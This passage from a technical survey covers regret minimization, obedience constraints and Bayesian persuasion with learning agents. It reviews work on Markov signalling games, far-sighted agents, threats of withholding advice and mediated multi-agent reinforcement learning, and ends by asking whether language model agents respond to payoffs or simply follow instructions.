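Such a mediator must also account for false reports. Fujii defines "untruthful swap regret" as the most an agent could have gained by acting as if it had different information and also replacing the resulting actions. If this regret, averaged over rounds, goes to zero for every agent, average play approaches a communication equilibrium, in which agents report truthfully and obey. For an agent with $K$ possible pieces of information and $n$ actions, Fujii gives an algorithm whose average regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\max(\log K,\, n\log n)/T}$ and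 proves that this rate is the best possible. Guarding against false reports therefore slows learning only slightly unless $K$ is very large.

### Meeting the constraints without following the messages

The constraints that learning satisfies apply to the actions the agents took, which may differ from those the principal recommended. Suppose the principal fully discloses the roles in the original example, without the bonus, and both agents ignore the messages and rest. Always working would have lost each agent 0.1 per round, so neither has swap regret, and their average play is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Yet each agent would have gained 0.4 by working in any round where it was critical.

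Measuring regret separately for each message rules this out. If the agents don't affect each other's payoffs, the result for a single agent with no contextual regret and a positive margin applies to each agent, even while the others are still learning.

With the bonus of 0.05 and $q = 0.7$, even having no contextual regret doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two agents that always rest have none. The numbered messages that removed the worse equilibrium would help, because they eliminate refusal one number at a time, and no correlated equilibrium includes a choice eliminated in this way. Since each agent has only two actions, learners with no contextual regret would then eventually cooperate in almost every round.

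### What projected gradient ascent adds

Projected gradient ascent has no external regret, but that alone guarantees only the coarse condition. It also has no regret for replacing every action in a chosen set with a random action from outside it, or for arranging some actions in a ring and replacing each with one of its two neighbours at random. If average play meets all the resulting constraints, Ahunbay and Bichler call it a semicoarse correlated equilibrium.

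Playing one fixed action throughout is the set replacement in which the set contains every other action, so every semicoarse equilibrium is also a coarse one. In the game with two sites, agent 2 would have earned another 0.1 per round by replacing "idle" with a random site. The distribution in the table is therefore not semicoarse, and gradient learners cannot settle on it.

The extra constraints can make a large difference. Ahunbay and Bichler consider firms that compete on price, where the firm with the lowest price gets all the customers. For two firms with zero costs and linearly falling demand, they computed the equilibria furthest from competitive pricing on a grid of 50 price steps. Some coarse equilibria have prices well above zero, while in the most extreme semicoarse equilibrium both firms charge one step above zero.

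Semicoarse constraints also depend on how the designer lists the actions. If agent 2 had two identical ways of going left, a random replacement for "idle" would go left two thirds of the time. Duplicating an action has no such effect on coarse or correlated equilibria.

### A replacement that gradient ascent misses

Ahunbay and Bichler prove that a replacement rule belongs to the semicoarse family only if, for every three actions A, B and C, the probabilities of moving from A to B, B to C and C to A have the same sum as those of moving from A to C, C to B and B to A. A rule that replaces A with B and leaves B and C unchanged is not in the family, because the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

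They use rock-paper-scissors to show that this gap is real. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. With infinitely small steps, the agents' strategies can circle forever around the equal mix of the three actions. Suppose both agents always have the same strategy and follow the widest circle that keeps every probability at or above zero. Their average play is then:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
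| Rock | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Paper | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Scissors | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Each agent gets 0 on average, and any fixed action would also have earned 0, so the coarse constraints hold. But when an agent plays scissors, its partner plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Rock would earn 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 in those rounds, while scissors earns 0. The agent plays scissors in a third of rounds, so it would have gained 1/12 per round by replacing scissors with rock. By symmetry, obedience fails for every action.

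The semicoarse constraints all hold with equality. Replacing scissors with rock gains 1/4, replacing it with paper loses 1/4, and replacing it with a random choice between the two gains nothing. Swapping rock and paper gains 1/4 in rounds with rock and loses 1/4 in rounds with paper. The gains and losses from the other covered replacements cancel in the same way.

This average play is a semicoarse equilibrium but not a correlated one. Every correlated equilibrium is also semicoarse, because the semicoarse condition rules out fewer deviations, so the set of semicoarse equilibria can be larger. Ahunbay and Bichler at one point reverse this relationship, describing the semicoarse equilibria as a subset of the correlated ones.

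### Proximal regret

*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, by Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), gives a broader guarantee for gradient descent, which is the same method stated in terms of losses. They consider replacements of the agent's whole strategy $x$, its list of action probabilities. For any penalty function $f$ that satisfies a mild continuity condition, the replacement is

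$$\operatorname{prox}_f(x) = \arg\min_{x'} \left\{ f(x') + \tfrac12 \lVert x' - x \rVert^2 \right\}$$

The replacement for $x$ is the strategy that best trades off a low penalty $f$ against closeness to $x$. If $f$ is zero at one strategy and infinite everywhere else, the replacement is always that strategy, which gives external regret. Proximal regret is what the agent would have gained from the best replacement of this form, and it lies strictly between external and swap regret.

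The proof tracks the minimum value in the formula, which they write as $M_f(x)$. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $G$ the greatest possible length of a gradient and $r_t$ the agent's gain if it had used the replacement in round $t$. A gradient step changes $M_f$ by a limited amount:

$$M_f(x_{t+1}) \;\le\; M_f(x_t) - \eta\, r_t + \tfrac12 \eta^2 G^2$$

A replacement that would have gained a lot therefore lowers $M_f$. But $M_f$ can vary by at most $D^2/2$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two strategies, and this limits the total gain. Over $T$ rounds with the best fixed step size, the total gain is at most $GD\sqrt{T}$ for every $f$ at once.

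In the original role example, working earns 0.4 or −0.6 and resting earns 0, so $G = 0.6$ and $D = \sqrt2$. If an agent learns separately for each message, its average regret over the rounds when it hears "work" is at most 0.01 after 7,200 such rounds. At $q = 1/2$, this bound limits disobedience to about 15% of those rounds.

If an agent chooses only its probability $x$ of working, the theorem of Cai and colleagues covers exactly the rules whose replacement for $x$ never falls as $x$ rises. For example, it covers the rule of working for certain whenever $x$ was above 0.7 and resting otherwise, but not the rule of resting whenever $x$ was above 0.7 and leaving $x$ unchanged otherwise. With more actions, the guarantee extends to every linear replacement described by a symmetric matrix, and in games with finitely many actions these give exactly the semicoarse constraints. Replacing scissors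 with rock isn't described by a symmetric matrix, so this theorem doesn't cover it either.

If all agents use optimistic gradient descent, a variant that uses the last gradient to predict the next, each agent's regret grows only like $T^{1/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. The proof covers only convex penalty functions.

### Why neural networks fall outside the theorems

These guarantees require a convex set of strategies, meaning that any mixture of two strategies is also a strategy, and payoffs that are concave in the agent's own strategy, which includes linear payoffs. Both conditions hold when an agent's strategy is its action probabilities. If the strategy is instead a neural network's weights, the payoff is generally not concave, because the weights affect the probabilities nonlinearly.

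Even the policy with a single logistic parameter $\theta$ has this problem, because its gradient nearly vanishes when the agent almost always does the same thing. When the agent obeys 1% of the time and the margin is 1/15, the slope of the payoff is only about 0.0007, although obeying would gain the agent 0.067 each time it hears "work". Small changes to $\theta$ therefore gain the agent almost nothing. For games without concave payoffs, Cai and colleagues obtain only local guarantees, which limit what an agent could gain from certain kinds of small changes, so a network can satisfy them and still ignore its messages.

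The theorems also assume that the agent sees the full gradient, meaning the payoff each action would have earned against the others' current strategies. An agent trained by reinforcement learning sees only the payoff of the action it took and has to estimate the rest. Cai and colleagues' inequality holds for any vectors the algorithm receives, but the bound grows with the vectors' squared length. A standard unbiased estimate divides the reward by the probability of the action, so it becomes very large when an agent tries a rare action.

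The calculation for 7,200 rounds also assumed that the agent can adjust its response to each message separately. A network that shares weights across messages may be unable to do this.

Finally, the theorems describe average play, whereas developers usually deploy the network from the end of training. In the rock-paper-scissors example, training might stop when both agents play scissors with probability 2/3 and rock and paper with probability 1/6 each. Either agent could then gain 1/2 per round by always playing rock, although its external regret over all of training is zero. To reproduce the average play, a developer would have to pick a moment of training at random and restore all the agents from that same moment.

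### Algorithms with low swap regret, and their cost

Some algorithms do guarantee obedience for any number of actions. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, credit Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour with a general way to build one from ordinary learners:

1. The agent runs one learner for each action. The learner for scissors, for example, proposes probabilities for what to play instead of scissors.
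2. The agent finds a strategy that stays the same when it replaces each action according to that action's learner, and plays it.
3. Each learner receives the payoffs of all actions, scaled by the probability with which the agent played the learner's own action.

The second step makes playing the strategy equivalent to following all the proposals. The scissors learner's external regret therefore measures what the agent could have gained by replacing scissors with another action, and the agent's swap regret is the sum of all the learners' external regrets.

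With $n$ actions, the average swap regret is of order $\sqrt{n \log n / T}$, compared with $\sqrt{\log n / T}$ for external regret, so reaching the same accuracy takes about $n$ times as many rounds. This is practical for an agent choosing among five actions, but not for one choosing among all possible paragraphs of text. The agent must also solve a system of $n$ linear equations in every round.

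Peng and Rubinstein found an algorithm that needs far fewer rounds when there are many actions and low accuracy is enough. It brings average swap regret below $\varepsilon$ within $(\log n/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, where the $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. A second team independently found a very similar algorithm. The table sets all hidden constants to 1, so it shows only how the number of rounds scales.

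| Actions | Target for average swap regret | Rounds, Blum and Mansour | Rounds, Peng and Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 28,000 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 690,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Obedience needs the higher accuracy because, with a margin of 1/15, an average regret of 0.1 does not limit how often an agent disobeys. Peng and Rubinstein also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in $1/\varepsilon$ when the number of actions is large enough.

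The difficulty remains in games of many steps, where a strategy specifies an action for every possible situation. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that in such games, any algorithm that minimizes swap regret over whole strategies needs a number of rounds exponential in either the size of the game or the accuracy. Other researchers have found efficient algorithms for linear replacements, including those whose matrix is not symmetric, but these algorithms are much more complicated than gradient descent. Some rely on the ellipsoid method, a slow general-purpose optimization technique, and a newer one solves a zero-sum game at each of its own steps.

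## Do deep reinforcement learning agents learn to use messages, and what changes in tasks of many steps?

The regret guarantees do not cover neural networks trained on sampled rewards, so we can only find out by experiment whether such networks learn to follow messages. In 2023, Lin and colleagues made the first direct attempt. They trained a principal and an agent together, each on its own reward, to see whether the principal could learn to send messages that the agent would act on. Neither had any prior knowledge of the task, and the principal made no commitment.

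### Two networks that learn together

In their model, which they call a Markov signalling game, each step runs as follows:

1. The principal sees the full state $s$. The agent sees only a part of it, $o$, and the principal knows which part.
2. The principal's network sends message $m$ with probability $\varphi_w(m \mid s,o)$, where $w$ stands for the network's weights.
3. The agent's network takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid o,m)$.
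4. Both collect their rewards, and the next state follows. Rewards and next state depend on $s$ and $a$, but not on the message.

The agent learns by an ordinary policy gradient and treats the message as part of its observation. Whenever the principal's network changes, the messages imply something different about the state, and the agent has to relearn how to respond to each one. Early in training the messages are close to random, so the agent may learn to ignore them, and the two can then get stuck in the uninformative equilibrium.

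### The signalling gradient

The principal could also use an ordinary policy gradient, with messages as its actions. Lin and colleagues add a term. Write $V_P$ for the principal's expected total reward and $Q_P(s,a)$ for what it expects from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Their signalling gradient is

$$\nabla_w V_P \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,Q_P(s,a)\,\bigl(\nabla_w \log \varphi_w(m \mid s,o) + \nabla_w \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,m)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

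The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is computed through the agent's policy and measures how a small change in the message would change the agent's choice of action. A message picked from a list cannot change by a small amount, so Lin and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax technique, which replaces the random pick with a smooth approximation.

They argue that the gradient is biased without the second term. This does not hold if the agent's policy is fixed and the messages come from a list. In the letter example, suppose the employer hires with probability $x$ after message 1 and $y$ after message 0, and the professor sends message 1 about weak students with probability $q$. Two thirds of the students are weak, so raising $q$ changes the professor's payoff at the rate $\tfrac23(x-y)$. The ordinary policy gradient averages to

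$$\tfrac23\left[q \cdot \frac{x}{q} - (1-q)\cdot\frac{y}{1-q}\right] = \tfrac23(x-y)$$

which is the same. What the ordinary gradient does miss is how the agent's own training will respond to a new disclosure rule, and Lin and colleagues leave that effect to future work. The second term may still help in practice, because it gives the principal direct information about how its messages move the agent. With rewards alone, the principal has to find this out by trial and error.

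### The extended obedience constraints

The other new element is a version of the obedience constraint for learning agents. In a task of many steps there is no fixed prior over states, because the agent's actions affect which states occur. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the prior with $d(s)$, the frequency of state $s$ under the current behaviour of both networks. In place of the agent's immediate payoff they use $Q_A(s,a)$, its expected total reward from now on. If each message names an action, the constraint is

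$$\sum_s d(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[Q_A(s,a) - Q_A(s,a')\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

They did not want the messages to name actions, however. They argue that a learner faced with direct orders tends either to follow them completely or to ignore them, and that occasional bad orders early in training push it towards ignoring them. So they let messages be arbitrary symbols and compare the agent's response to the message it got with its response to some other message $m'$:

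$$C(m,m') = \sum_s d(s)\,\varphi_w(m \mid s,o) \sum_a \bigl[\pi_\theta(a \mid o,m) - \pi_\theta(a \mid o,m')\bigr]\,Q_A(s,a) \;\ge\; 0$$

When an agent receives $m$, it should do at least as well in expectation by responding to $m$ as by acting as if it had received $m'$.

In the letter example, let $p$ be the probability that the professor sends message 1 about a strong student. Then

$$C(1,0) = (x-y)\,\frac{p-2q}{3}$$

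If the employer always hires after message 1 and never after message 0, this is the ordinary constraint, $q \le p/2$. If the employer responds almost the same way to both messages, $C(1,0)$ is close to zero whatever the professor does.

During training, the principal pays a penalty for each violated constraint. Leaving out the learning rate, its update is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \nabla_w V_P + \sum_{m,m'} \lambda\,\nabla_w \min\{0,\,C(m,m')\}$$

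The designer sets the weight $\lambda$ in advance. Lin and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights automatically during training, but fixed weights worked better. Their method estimates the gradient of $C$ from sampled steps and ignores the rule's effect on $d(s)$, so the estimate is biased in tasks of many steps.

### Recommendation letters

Lin and colleagues first trained a professor and an employer on the letter example, with two messages that had no prior meaning. They compared five ways of training the professor, with at least 15 random starting points for each, and included the runs that failed. One of the five, DIAL, comes from research on fully cooperative agents. It trains the sender only on feedback about the receiver's reward, not the sender's own.

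| How the professor learns | Outcome | Payoffs in theory (professor, employer) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Uninformative | 0, 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Uninformative | 0, 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Policy gradient with constraints | Professor's optimum | about 2/3, about 0 |
| Signalling gradient with constraints | Professor's optimum | about 2/3, about 0 |

Only the constraints affected the results here. Lin and colleagues expected the signalling gradient to have no effect, since one student's letter does not affect the next student.

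The formulas suggest why. At the start, both messages are about equally likely for every student, so $p = q = 1/2$. Suppose the employer happens to hire slightly more often after message 1. Without the constraints, the professor gains by sending message 1 more often about every student. The employer loses on average by hiring at random, so it learns to reject everyone. With the constraints, $C(1,0) = -(x-y)/6$ is negative from the start. The penalty pushes $p$ up and, if $\lambda$ is above 1, outweighs the professor's incentive to raise $q$. Message 1 begins to indicate strong students, which gives the employer a reason to hire after it.

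Training may have worked in the unconstrained runs. Without commitment, the letter game has only uninformative equilibria, so these networks found the solution of the game they were playing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues more generally that when rewards conflict, agents connected by a rich channel may have no reason to use most of its capacity, and that a crude protocol is then the correct answer. The penalty changes the game by keeping the professor away from rules that the employer would do better to ignore, and to that extent it substitutes for commitment.

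#### Messages with swapped meanings

In some runs message 1 came to mean "strong", and in others message 0 did. Each employer learned to interpret its own professor's messages correctly. This fits the account above. If the employer happens at first to hire more often after message 0, then $C(0,1)$ is the negative one, and message 0 becomes the recommendation.

Lin and colleagues say that a trained principal should be able to persuade any rational, self-interested agent it meets later. The swapped meanings are evidence against this, unless the new agent gets time to learn the code. For example, a professor who recommends students with message 1, at the optimal rate, might meet an employer from a run where message 0 was the recommendation. This employer would hire only the students the professor did not recommend. They are a third of all students and all weak, so the employer would lose 1/3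 on average across all students, which is worse than ignoring the letters. Recommendations in plain words might avoid this problem for agents that already understand language.

#### Asking for more than bare obedience

In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues required the constraints to hold with some room to spare, $\epsilon$. They measured the professor's honesty as the difference between the probabilities of sending message 1 about a strong and a weak student. It is 1 for honest letters, 1/2 under the professor's optimal rule and 0 for uninformative messages. (They ignore the sign, so that it does not matter which message means "strong".)

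Honesty rose with both $\epsilon$ and the penalty weight $\lambda$, and stopped rising at about $\epsilon = 0.15$ or $\lambda = 3.75$. If the requirement applied to "hire" alone, $q$ could be at most $1/2 - 3\epsilon/2$, so honesty should keep rising until $\epsilon = 1/3$. The trained professor's honesty levelled off much earlier, which makes $\epsilon$ at best a rough control on how much the principal discloses. The experiment measured only the professor's behaviour, not how often an employer obeys at a given margin.

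### Apples on a grid

In the second task, each episode lasts 50 steps. An agent moves around a 3×3 or 5×5 grid that holds one red apple and one green apple. The principal gets a reward when the agent reaches the red apple, and the agent gets one when it reaches the green apple. At every step, each also gets a penalty that grows with the agent's distance from the apple that brings it a reward. When the agent reaches an apple, a new one appears at a random place.

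By default the agent sees only its own position. The principal sees everything but cannot move, and its message is a pattern on a map of the grid. Lin and colleagues describe one strategy that could work, in which the principal directs the agent to the red apple but lets it detour to the green one when that is close. Over time this earns the agent more than wandering at random, so it has a reason to follow the messages.

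In this task, the signalling gradient mattered most. The full method, with both the gradient and the constraints, performed well on both grids. On the 3×3 grid, Lin and colleagues also varied what the agent could see. The principal received less reward when the agent could see its own position than when it saw nothing, and less still when the agent could also see the green apple. This agrees with the theory that a better-informed agent is harder to persuade.

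Although the task has many steps, the agent gave little weight to future rewards. In a later account of the project, Lin and colleagues report that they used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward one step away counted for 10% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 1%. They add that later runs also worked with factors up to 0.8.

### What the constraints leave to the agent

The extended obedience constraints are used only in the principal's training, so they do not make the agent obey. The agent gets no penalty for ignoring a message and follows one only if it learns to from its own reward.

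Even an agent that ignores all messages satisfies the constraints. Its policy is the same after $m$ and $m'$, so $C(m,m')$ is zero whether or not the messages are informative. For example, an employer that hires everyone satisfies them, although it would do better to hire no one. Lin and colleagues prove that their constraints lead to the same optimum as the ordinary ones, but this can hold only for an agent that already responds sensibly to the messages.

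The push from the penalty is also proportional to $x - y$, so it disappears once the employer treats both messages alike. The penalty can therefore keep a pair from sliding into the uninformative equilibrium, but cannot move a pair out of it. A designer who monitors only the constraints would see no violation in a pair that had stopped communicating, so the designer also has to check whether the agent's actions still change with the message.

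The principal also has privileged access during training. It needs an estimate of the agent's expected rewards, and it needs the agent's policy to compute $C$ and the second term of the signalling gradient. Lin and colleagues defend this as common practice in multi-agent training, where the networks share data in simulation and act separately afterwards. A company that trains all its agents can provide this access, but a principal that deals with someone else's agents would have to infer their policies from their behaviour.

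Finally, all the experiments have only one agent. Lin and colleagues formulate a version with several agents and private messages but do not test it, and they leave open how the constraints should account for the effect of one agent's message on the others' payoffs. For rational agents, the constraints behind Bayes correlated equilibrium already account for this effect. Zhang (2021), in *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design*, extends the idea of obedience to groups of agents in tasks of many steps. *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2021) warns that success depends on the principal having accurate beliefs about how the agents decide, which is difficult when the agents are trained networks.

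Some later work keeps the learning agent but changes the principal's problem. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the agent is not told the disclosure rule and has to infer it over many rounds, so the principal looks for a rule that is both profitable and easy to infer. Other work, such as *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), moves to language models.

### Why an agent that looks ahead may disobey

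An agent trained on its total reward has reasons to disobey that do not arise in a single decision. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places: a start, a junction and a goal that the principal wants the agent to reach.

At the start, the agent can take action A or B to move to the junction. One of the two matches a hidden fact, which is drawn at random at every step. The agent gets 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. It also has a third action, which it prefers when it knows nothing about the hidden fact. The principal gets 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch or the third action. Both discount rewards by half at each step.

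Suppose the principal always reveals the fact. A myopic agent, which cares only about its immediate reward, picks the matching action, moves to the junction and goes on to the goal, giving the principal a payoff of 6. A far-sighted agent, which maximizes its total discounted reward, returns from the junction to the start to collect another point with the principal's help, and repeats this loop forever. The principal then gets 1 at every other step, for a discounted total of $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$.

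The principal can make the loop less attractive by giving worse advice. If it names the matching action 10% of the time and picks between A and B at random otherwise, its advice is right 55% of the time, and following it earns the agent 0.1 per visit instead of 1. The agent will still leave the start for that reward, but it will no longer return for it.

How strong this temptation is depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose that disobeying costs the agent its obedience margin $\Delta$ now but earns it an extra $g$ in every later round. The agent gains by disobeying if

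$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,g > \Delta$$

With a margin of 1/15, as for the critical agent and the backup at $q = 1/2$, this requires $g$ to be above 0.6 when $\gamma = 0.1$. An extra 0.017 per round is enough when $\gamma = 0.8$, and 0.0007 is enough when $\gamma = 0.99$. A margin that is ample for a nearly myopic agent, such as the one in the grid experiments, can therefore be far too small for an agent trained on long tasks.

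Whether an agent learns to disobey also depends on how disobedience would benefit it. In the loop, the disclosure rule never changes, and the agent gains by moving back to a place where advice is valuable. An agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient on total reward can learn to do this. But an employer that rejects good candidates to force more honest letters gains only if its refusals change the professor's rule, and standard training does not credit an action with its effect on another network's later updates. Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent that accounts for this effect could learn to hold out for better information, but they did not test this.

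### Threats and promises

Gan and colleagues show that a principal can compute its best rule against a myopic agent in polynomial time. For a far-sighted agent, they consider rules without memory, in which the advice depends only on the current situation. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a share of the best payoff noticeably larger than $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of situations in which the hidden fact is uncertain. This holds even if the hidden fact has only two possible values.

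Their remedy is for the principal to threaten to stop giving advice for good after the agent first disobeys. They first solve the problem for an agent that cares about future rewards but assumes that it will get no more advice. For such an agent, the value of the future does not depend on the disclosure rule, so the problem is as easy as the myopic one. They then prove that a far-sighted agent facing the threat obeys the same rule, because it expects at least as much from obeying as from continuing without advice, which it would have to do if it disobeyed.

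In the loop example, the principal reveals the fact at the start, tells the agent at the junction to continue to the goal, and goes silent if the agent turns back. The principal earns more this way than with the vague advice. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compares this threat of silence to the "grim trigger" of repeated games, in which a player never cooperates again after a single defection.

The threat works only if the principal can see what the agent did and is willing to carry out the threat, even though withholding advice may hurt the principal as much as the agent. A trained agent also has to learn that the threat exists. To do so, it must disobey during training, lose the advice, and continue long enough for the loss to affect its total reward.

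Gan and colleagues tested their rules on random problems with 10 situations, 10 actions and 10 possible values of the hidden fact, and on simulated road networks. Advice improved the principal's payoff considerably. When the two sides' interests were at least partly aligned, the payoff came close to what the principal would get by controlling the agent. In the random problems, it made little difference whether the agent was myopic, because all actions led to equally good futures on average. Gan and colleagues computed the agents' best responses rather than training the agents.

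The negative result applies to rules with no memory or with a fixed, short one. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, show that a principal with a full memory can do better and that its problem is also easier. In their model the task has a fixed number of steps, and the principal again stops advising after disobedience. Let $V(a,s)$ be the agent's expected future reward after action $a$ if it keeps obeying, and $\hat V(a',s)$ its expected future reward after $a'$ without any further advice. Leaving out the agent's visible situation, the obedience constraint becomes

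$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\varphi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[u(a,s) + V(a,s) - u(a',s) - \hat V(a',s)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

where the rule $\varphi$ may depend on everything that has happened so far. The future terms let the principal ask for something costly now and repay the agent later with better information.

In a two-round version of the original example with a critical agent and a backup, roles are drawn anew each round, there is no discounting, and work in the first round is worth twice as much to the principal. Using $q = 2/3$ in both rounds gives the principal $2 \times \tfrac53 + \tfrac53 = 5$. The principal can instead tell both agents to work in the first round, whatever their roles, and promise to use $q = 1/3$ in the second. The first message carries no information, and obeying it lowers each agent's expected payoff by 0.1. But the second-round advice raises an agent's expected payoff by $0.2 -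 0.3 \times \tfrac13 = 0.1$, and an agent that rests in the first round loses this gain. The agents are therefore just willing to obey, and the principal gets $2 \times 2 + \tfrac43 \approx 5.33$.

If we checked each round separately, we would wrongly predict that the agents disobey in the first round. They would disobey if they discounted the second round heavily or doubted that the principal would keep its word. Once the first round is over, the principal would rather use $q = 2/3$ again.

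Storing the whole history would take too much memory in a long task, so Bernasconi and colleagues have the principal track one number, the future reward it has promised the agent. At each step, the principal chooses its recommendations and the next promise so that together they deliver the reward already promised. They prove that such rules do as well as any rule that uses the full history. Their algorithm finds one that earns the principal at least the optimal payoff, in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\epsilon$, but the agent may lose up to $\epsilon$ by obeying. A learner could eventually discover this loss and stop obeying, so a designer would have to add some margin in favour of obeying.

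Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, accept a slightly lower payoff for the principal to satisfy the agent's constraints exactly. Their model also lets the agent hold private information and the principal take actions of its own. After each step, both sides must learn everything that happened. Without this requirement, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and so believed to be harder than any problem in NP. If the principal does not know how the task works, it can learn over $T$ episodes with a total regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for both sides.

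### A stream of short-sighted agents

Other researchers study only myopic agents, which consider just their own immediate payoff. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Markov persuasion processes, in which a principal with long-term aims advises a stream of agents who each act once, such as a platform advising drivers or shoppers. Because the agents are myopic, the ordinary obedience constraint applies at every step, while the principal also considers how each action changes the situation for later agents. Wu and colleagues cite the hardness result of Gan and colleagues as a reason to assume myopic agents, and *Markov Persuasion Processes* (2024) keeps the assumption. It suits an AI agent that handles one call, keeps no memory and gets its reward at once, but not an agent trained on the total reward of a long episode in which the same principal advises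 it throughout.

Wu and colleagues also consider a principal that doesn't know the prior at the start. If it acts on an estimate, it may send recommendations that the agents, who know the prior, have reason to reject. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the principal's rewards to encourage exploration, but it uses only rules that satisfy the obedience constraints for every prior still consistent with the data. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

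This caution leaves the agents a margin. Suppose the professor knows only that between 30% and 36% of students are strong. A rule that works for every prior in this range can recommend at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the weak students. If the true share is 1/3, this rule raises the employer's margin on "hire" from zero to 0.077 and lowers the professor's payoff from 0.667 to 0.619. As the professor gathers data, the range narrows and the margin shrinks towards zero. This is safe with rational agents, but it gives a learning agent less and less reason to obey.

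### Trained mediators for several agents

The closest experiments with larger groups use a mediator that acts for the agents instead of advising them. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), each agent chooses between acting for itself and handing its decision to the mediator. The mediator tries to maximize the total reward of the agents that join. The agents and the mediator learn at the same time by policy gradient, and each agent has its own network and learns only from its own reward.

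In a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. When they could let a mediator act for them, both did so in about 96% of cases. The mediator learned to cooperate when both agents had joined and to defect when only one had, so an agent that joined did not risk cooperating while the other defected.

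With three or more agents, some can gain by staying out while the others cooperate. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints to the mediator's training. An agent that joins must expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and an agent that stays out must expect no more than it would get by joining. Violations affect only the mediator's training, just as they affect only the sender's in Lin and colleagues' method. Unlike in that method, the penalty weights change during training and keep rising while a constraint is violated.

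They tested this in a public good game. Each of three agents can contribute one unit to a pot, which is doubled and split equally. If two agents join the mediator and it contributes for both, each gains 1/3, while the third gets 4/3 without contributing. The third agent would get only 1 if all three joined. To remove the incentive to stay out, the mediator should contribute only 75% of the time when just two agents have joined, which lowers the outsider's average payoff to 1. The constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time.

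| Agents | Reward without mediator | Agents joining, no constraints | Reward, no constraints | Agents joining, with constraints | Reward, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 66% | 0.65 | 92% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 16% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.01 | 93% | 0.82 |

Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the constraints, the mediator achieved almost nothing in the larger groups (ten agents, with the pot multiplied by 2, and 25 agents, with the pot multiplied by 5).

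A mediator that pursues the total reward can also fail by asking too much of one agent. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the second agent can sacrifice its own payoff for a larger total, the unconstrained mediator learned to sacrifice that agent's payoff, and the agent joined only 0.2% of the time. With the constraints, the mediator mixed sacrifice with ordinary cooperation, and both agents joined at least 98% of the time. The total payoff was about 4.35, close to the maximum of 4.5 that the constraints allow.

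In tasks of several steps, Ivanov and colleagues varied how long an agent commits when it joins. In a two-step dilemma, cooperating in the first step hurts the first agent, but cooperating in both steps benefits it overall. The first agent joined in the first step only 1% of the time when the agents decided at each step, but 99% of the time when they had to decide once for both steps. With a longer commitment, the constraints need to hold only on average over the period, much as a promise of better information later can make up for a request that hurts the agent now.

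These results are good evidence that policy gradient agents, even in groups of 25, respond to whether an incentive constraint holds. But they concern whether agents join a mediator, not whether they obey its recommendations. An agent that has joined cannot refuse what the mediator does on its behalf, so joining resembles deciding in advance whether to follow all recommendations, the case covered by the weaker constraint from *The Power of Signaling*. An agent that receives a private recommendation can still refuse after reading it. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator also knows no more than the agents do, and they leave to future work mediators that recommend actions or have extra information.

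## Do language model agents follow recommendations when it pays and refuse when it does not?

A language model agent may follow a recommendation because obeying gives it a higher payoff, or because it tends to follow instructions. Developers train these models with gradient methods, but rarely on the game an agent will later play, and they reward the models for doing what people ask. Compliance alone therefore doesn't show that payoffs affect the agent's choice. Showing that requires evidence that the agent complies when the obedience constraint holds and refuses when it fails.

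Suppose we explain the original role example to a language model and send it the message "work". If the principal sends a backup agent this message half the time, an agent that receives it is critical with probability 2/3. This is above the 0.6 threshold for working, so a rational agent works. If the principal sends a backup agent the message 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.53 and a rational agent rests. An agent that always follows instructions works in both cases, and one that distrusts the principal rests in both, so we need to test both rates to tell the three kinds of agent apart.

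Language models respond to more than payoffs. *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, a 2026 paper on how role descriptions affect agents, summarizes earlier tests as showing that models rely on heuristics and the meaning of words more than on explicit incentives. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which should make no difference to an agent that maximizes its payoff, but GPT-4o played more selfishly when the payoffs were smaller. Models also often reversed their behaviour when the game was in Vietnamese instead of English.

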